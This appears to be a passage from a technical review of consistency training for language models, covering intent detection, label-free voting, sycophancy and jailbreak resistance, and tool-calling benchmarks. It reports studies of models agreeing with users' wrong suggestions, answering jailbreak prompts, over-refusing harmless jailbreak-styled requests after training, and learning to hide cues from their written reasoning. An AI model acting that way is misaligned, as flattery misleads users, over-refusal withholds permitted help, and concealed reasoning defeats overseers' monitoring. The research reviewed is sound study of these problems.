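On average, PPCL recovered 59% of the drop for intents and 69% for slots. Augmentation with roughly ten times as many copies recovered 58% and 59%, about the same as PPCL for intents but less for slots. Training with the same copies and labels as PPCL but no penalty recovered about 46% and 49%, so the penalty added about 13 points for intents and 20 for slots. The penalty achieved little without labels for the copies. Similarly, in the synonym experiments with ATFL, pairing needed cross-entropy on the altered texts.

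On ATIS and SNIPS, the initial drops ranged from 1.4% to 8.4% for intents and from 5.7% to 41.1% for slots. Adding the penalty to labelled copies improved the result in all 12 comparisons on these datasets and in all six on MASSIVE. Some of the gains are tiny, but improvement in all 18 comparisons is hard to attribute to chance. The effect of the averaged penalty for paraphrases on slots varied, with the drop shrinking from 29.0% to 28.5% on SNIPS and from 9.0% to 3.2% on ATIS.

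This is better evidence for a penalty than the Facebook study, where pairing added little to augmentation and lowered accuracy on ordinary requests. But the researchers report the results of the mitigation methods only as relative drops, which can hide a loss of accuracy on clean requests. If accuracy is 89% on clean requests and 80% on perturbed ones, the drop is 10.1%. A model that scores 85% and 80% has a drop of only 5.9%, though it is worse on clean requests and no better on perturbed ones. The researchers also tuned the three weights separately for each dataset and generated the training and test perturbations in the same way, so the recovery may be smaller for wording from another source.

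### Sound-alike words and changed requests

Sound-alike words are an unusual case for a consistency penalty because they change the literal meaning while the intended label stays the same. In one example, "give me more lite", a request to turn up the lights, became "give mi moore lite". The fine-tuned model treated "mi moore" as a person and predicted a request about an email contact. After training with PPCL, it predicted the lighting intent again.

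The penalty is appropriate here if the words came from a speech recogniser, since the speaker asked for more light. For typed text, the first prediction is less obviously a mistake, because Moore is a common surname. Training on such pairs teaches the model to assume a recognition error, which is sensible only where these errors are more common than unusual names. The substitutes also came from a pronouncing dictionary, not from a recogniser's actual output. A recogniser would probably not produce one of them, "wynn is the event going to start", since "when" is far more likely at the start of a question.

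A more serious problem is that the paraphrases may not keep the original meaning. The researchers present "set a reminder for today at ten am" as a paraphrase of "create an alarm for today at ten am". The model first classified the paraphrase as a calendar entry, which they count as a failure, and after PPCL as an alarm, which they count as a success. Many people would call it a calendar entry. The pair passed the similarity filter, so at least part of the recovery may come from learning to ignore real differences in meaning.

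### Choosing the shared answer without labels

PPCL needs a correct answer for every request, whereas *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati et al., 2025) trains without labels by using a vote across variants of each prompt. It presents each question in 4 to 15 templates that differ in wording and format, and computes which answer option the model prefers under each.

The options can have different lengths, so the method divides each option's log probability by its number of tokens. Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.3 and another has four tokens with probability 0.6 each. The short option has the higher total log probability (−1.2 against −2.0), but the long one has the higher log probability per token (−0.5 against −1.2).

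If more than half the templates lead to the same answer, the method uses that answer as the label and trains the model with cross-entropy to give it under every template. If there is no strict majority, the question contributes nothing to the loss. The method also picks the templates that support the majority answer most confidently. A KL divergence term pulls the output distributions of the remaining templates towards the average of the confident ones, and a Jensen-Shannon term draws the confident ones closer to each other. When all templates already agree with high confidence, only the cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon terms apply.

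The choice of target addresses a weakness of symmetric pairing. In the cat example, ALP pulled a good prediction and a bad one to their midpoint. Swarm distillation, an earlier unsupervised method, similarly pulls the predictions from all prompts towards their average, whether or not they agree with the majority.

Hejabi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on 11 datasets. The table gives the average changes in percentage points. Agreement, the chance that two randomly chosen templates lead to the same answer, was 66.9% before training.

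| Training | Agreement | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | −0.4 | +1.4 |
| Cross-entropy on the majority answer | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| Flip-Flop Consistency | +11.6 | +8.9 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the majority label. The two alignment terms add about half a point of F1 and do not improve agreement, so this experiment is much stronger evidence for a kind of augmentation that uses the model's own votes as labels than for a consistency penalty. The gains carry over to other tasks. When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another, mean F1 rose in 74 of 80 pairs, and by 7.6 points on average.

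The method fails when the majority is wrong. Suppose seven of ten templates lead to the same wrong answer and three to the right one. Two randomly chosen templates agree 53% of the time, and 30% of the answers are right. Training towards the majority answer can raise agreement to 100% and minimise the loss while reducing accuracy to zero.

On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Qwen's agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0%, while its F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, agreement rose from 59.5% to 65.1% and F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8. On CB and WSC, two other datasets where Qwen's majority answers were unreliable, agreement rose by 3.5 and 0.9 points and F1 barely changed. Agreement alone is therefore a poor measure of success. A small labelled sample would be enough to check whether the majority answers are worth learning from.

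### Matching outputs and matching activations

Sometimes the variation a model should ignore is extra text around a question. A user may write "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before a multiple-choice question, and many models then lean towards A. This tendency to agree with the user is called sycophancy. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) compares two ways of training models to answer as if the extra text were absent.

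Outputs were matched by first having the model answer the clean question, then fine-tuning it to write that same answer, token by token, when the prompt included the extra text. Using a single target text avoids having to compare answers of different lengths. The clean answer also stays fixed, so training can't pull it towards the bad answer to the prompt with extra text. This amounts to data augmentation with labels generated by the model itself.

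To match activations, they penalised differences inside the network. Let *h*<sub>θ,*t*,*l*</sub>(*x*) be the activations at token *t* and layer *l* for prompt *x*, and θ₀ the parameters before training. The penalty is the average over tokens and layers of

$$\left\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{clean}})\right\rVert^2$$

This has the same form as ALP's penalty, but it uses activations instead of logits and keeps the target frozen, as in the fine-tuning of CLIP's image encoder.

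The two prompts have different lengths, so the penalty covers only the tokens that both share at the end. These shared tokens include the whole question if the extra text comes before it, but there are almost no shared tokens if the extra text comes last. Irpan and colleagues first tried matching activations at all positions, but training became unstable.

The next table shows how often each model resisted a wrong suggestion from the user, and how often it answered a harmful request when the prompt contained a jailbreak (text designed to get around its refusals).

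| Model | Resisted, original | Resisted, outputs matched | Resisted, activations matched | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, outputs matched | Harmful answers, activations matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 54.4% | 2.1% | 16.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.3% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 72.4% |
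| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |

Matching outputs and matching activations reduced sycophancy about equally well, except on Gemini, where matching activations hardly helped. Matching outputs was far more effective against jailbreaks on every model. The two methods also seem to change the network in different ways. On Gemma 3 4B, matching outputs moved the activations for the clean and perturbed prompts further apart, so a model can learn to give the same answer without processing the prompts alike.

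Consistency training against jailbreaks made Gemini refuse more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. It answered 98.1% of them before training, 73.1% after matching outputs and 95.2% after matching activations. All the training pairs had a refusal as their shared answer, so a model could learn to refuse whatever looks like a jailbreak, regardless of the request inside it. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would reduce this problem, but they didn't test it. They kept only pairs in which the model had refused the clean request, because consistency training would otherwise have made some unsafe answers more consistent.

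### Matching only the behaviour that matters

Training a model to copy the whole answer to the clean question can also teach it to hide what influenced its answer. A model that writes out its reasoning may mention a cue in the prompt, such as the user's preference for answer A. The answer to the clean question contains no such remark, so training on it discourages the remark along with the bias. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. After output matching, the models mentioned the cue much less often when it still changed their answers, so anyone reading the reasoning to detect bias would miss more of it.

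Their alternative matches only how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose a model picks the suggested answer in 40% of its responses when the prompt contains the suggestion and in 5% when it doesn't. Each response to the biased prompt gets the reward

$$-(p-p_{\text{ref}})(T-p)$$

where *p* is 0.4, *p*<sub>ref</sub> is 0.05, and *T* is 1 if the response follows the suggestion and 0 if not. Following it gives −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and not following it gives +0.14. Once the two rates are equal, every reward is zero. Nothing in the reward depends on the wording, so the length of the answers no longer matters and the model remains free to mention the cue.

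Imran and colleagues trained on one kind of cue and tested on five others. Output matching reduced bias on the trained cue more than rate matching did. On the other five, the two methods did equally well for Llama, but only rate matching reduced the average bias for GPT OSS. Rate matching also largely preserved mentions of the cue, although GPT OSS mentioned the trained one less often. It needed only 64 questions, but the model had to write 128 responses to each of the two versions of every question, or 16,384 in total.

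### Reworded requests to tool-calling agents

Many assistants now act on a request by choosing a software tool and filling in its arguments, which is similar to identifying an intent and its slots. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 199 such tasks. Most were open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and one was OpenAI's o4-mini. Typos, reworded requests and reworded tool descriptions together lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 4.9 points, depending on the model. All 21 models did worse, although no single model's drop is convincing because the uncertainty for each is about seven points. Misleading information about the tools lowered accuracy by around 40 points, and runtime errors lowered it by around 30.

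Rewording can cause larger losses under other conditions. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor that found losses of 13% to 19% from rephrased requests and changes to the set of tools, often because an argument no longer exactly matched the expected value.

Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) found a larger drop in *ToolRobustBench*, which tested seven models in a simulated environment. Average success fell from 97.9% to 77.3% when they altered the request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 100% to 78.5%, and GPT-5.4 mini from 98.4% to 78.1%. But the alterations included vague quantities, distracting details and contradictory instructions as well as indirect wording, so the 20-point drop is not the effect of paraphrasing alone.

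Some of these altered requests would make bad pairs for a consistency penalty. If a request no longer states a quantity clearly, asking the user may be better than guessing the original value. A contradictory instruction may also justify a different action. The benchmark, however, counts only the original tool call as correct.

Current models still lose accuracy when a request changes, but plain rewording appears to cause only a small part of that loss for most models tested. Neither benchmark includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the effect on them is uncertain.

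The agent studies also don't show whether a consistency penalty works better than augmentation. Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on perturbed tasks, without a consistency penalty. Its accuracy on perturbed tasks rose from 40.4% to 46.3%, with no significant change on clean ones. The gain was mainly on tasks with misleading tool information or runtime errors, since rewording had lowered the original model's accuracy by only about two points.

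If someone did add a penalty, it would matter where in the answer it applied. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, about 90% of the failures on altered requests began with the wrong tool. A penalty averaged over a 30-token call would give a three-token tool name only a tenth of the weight.
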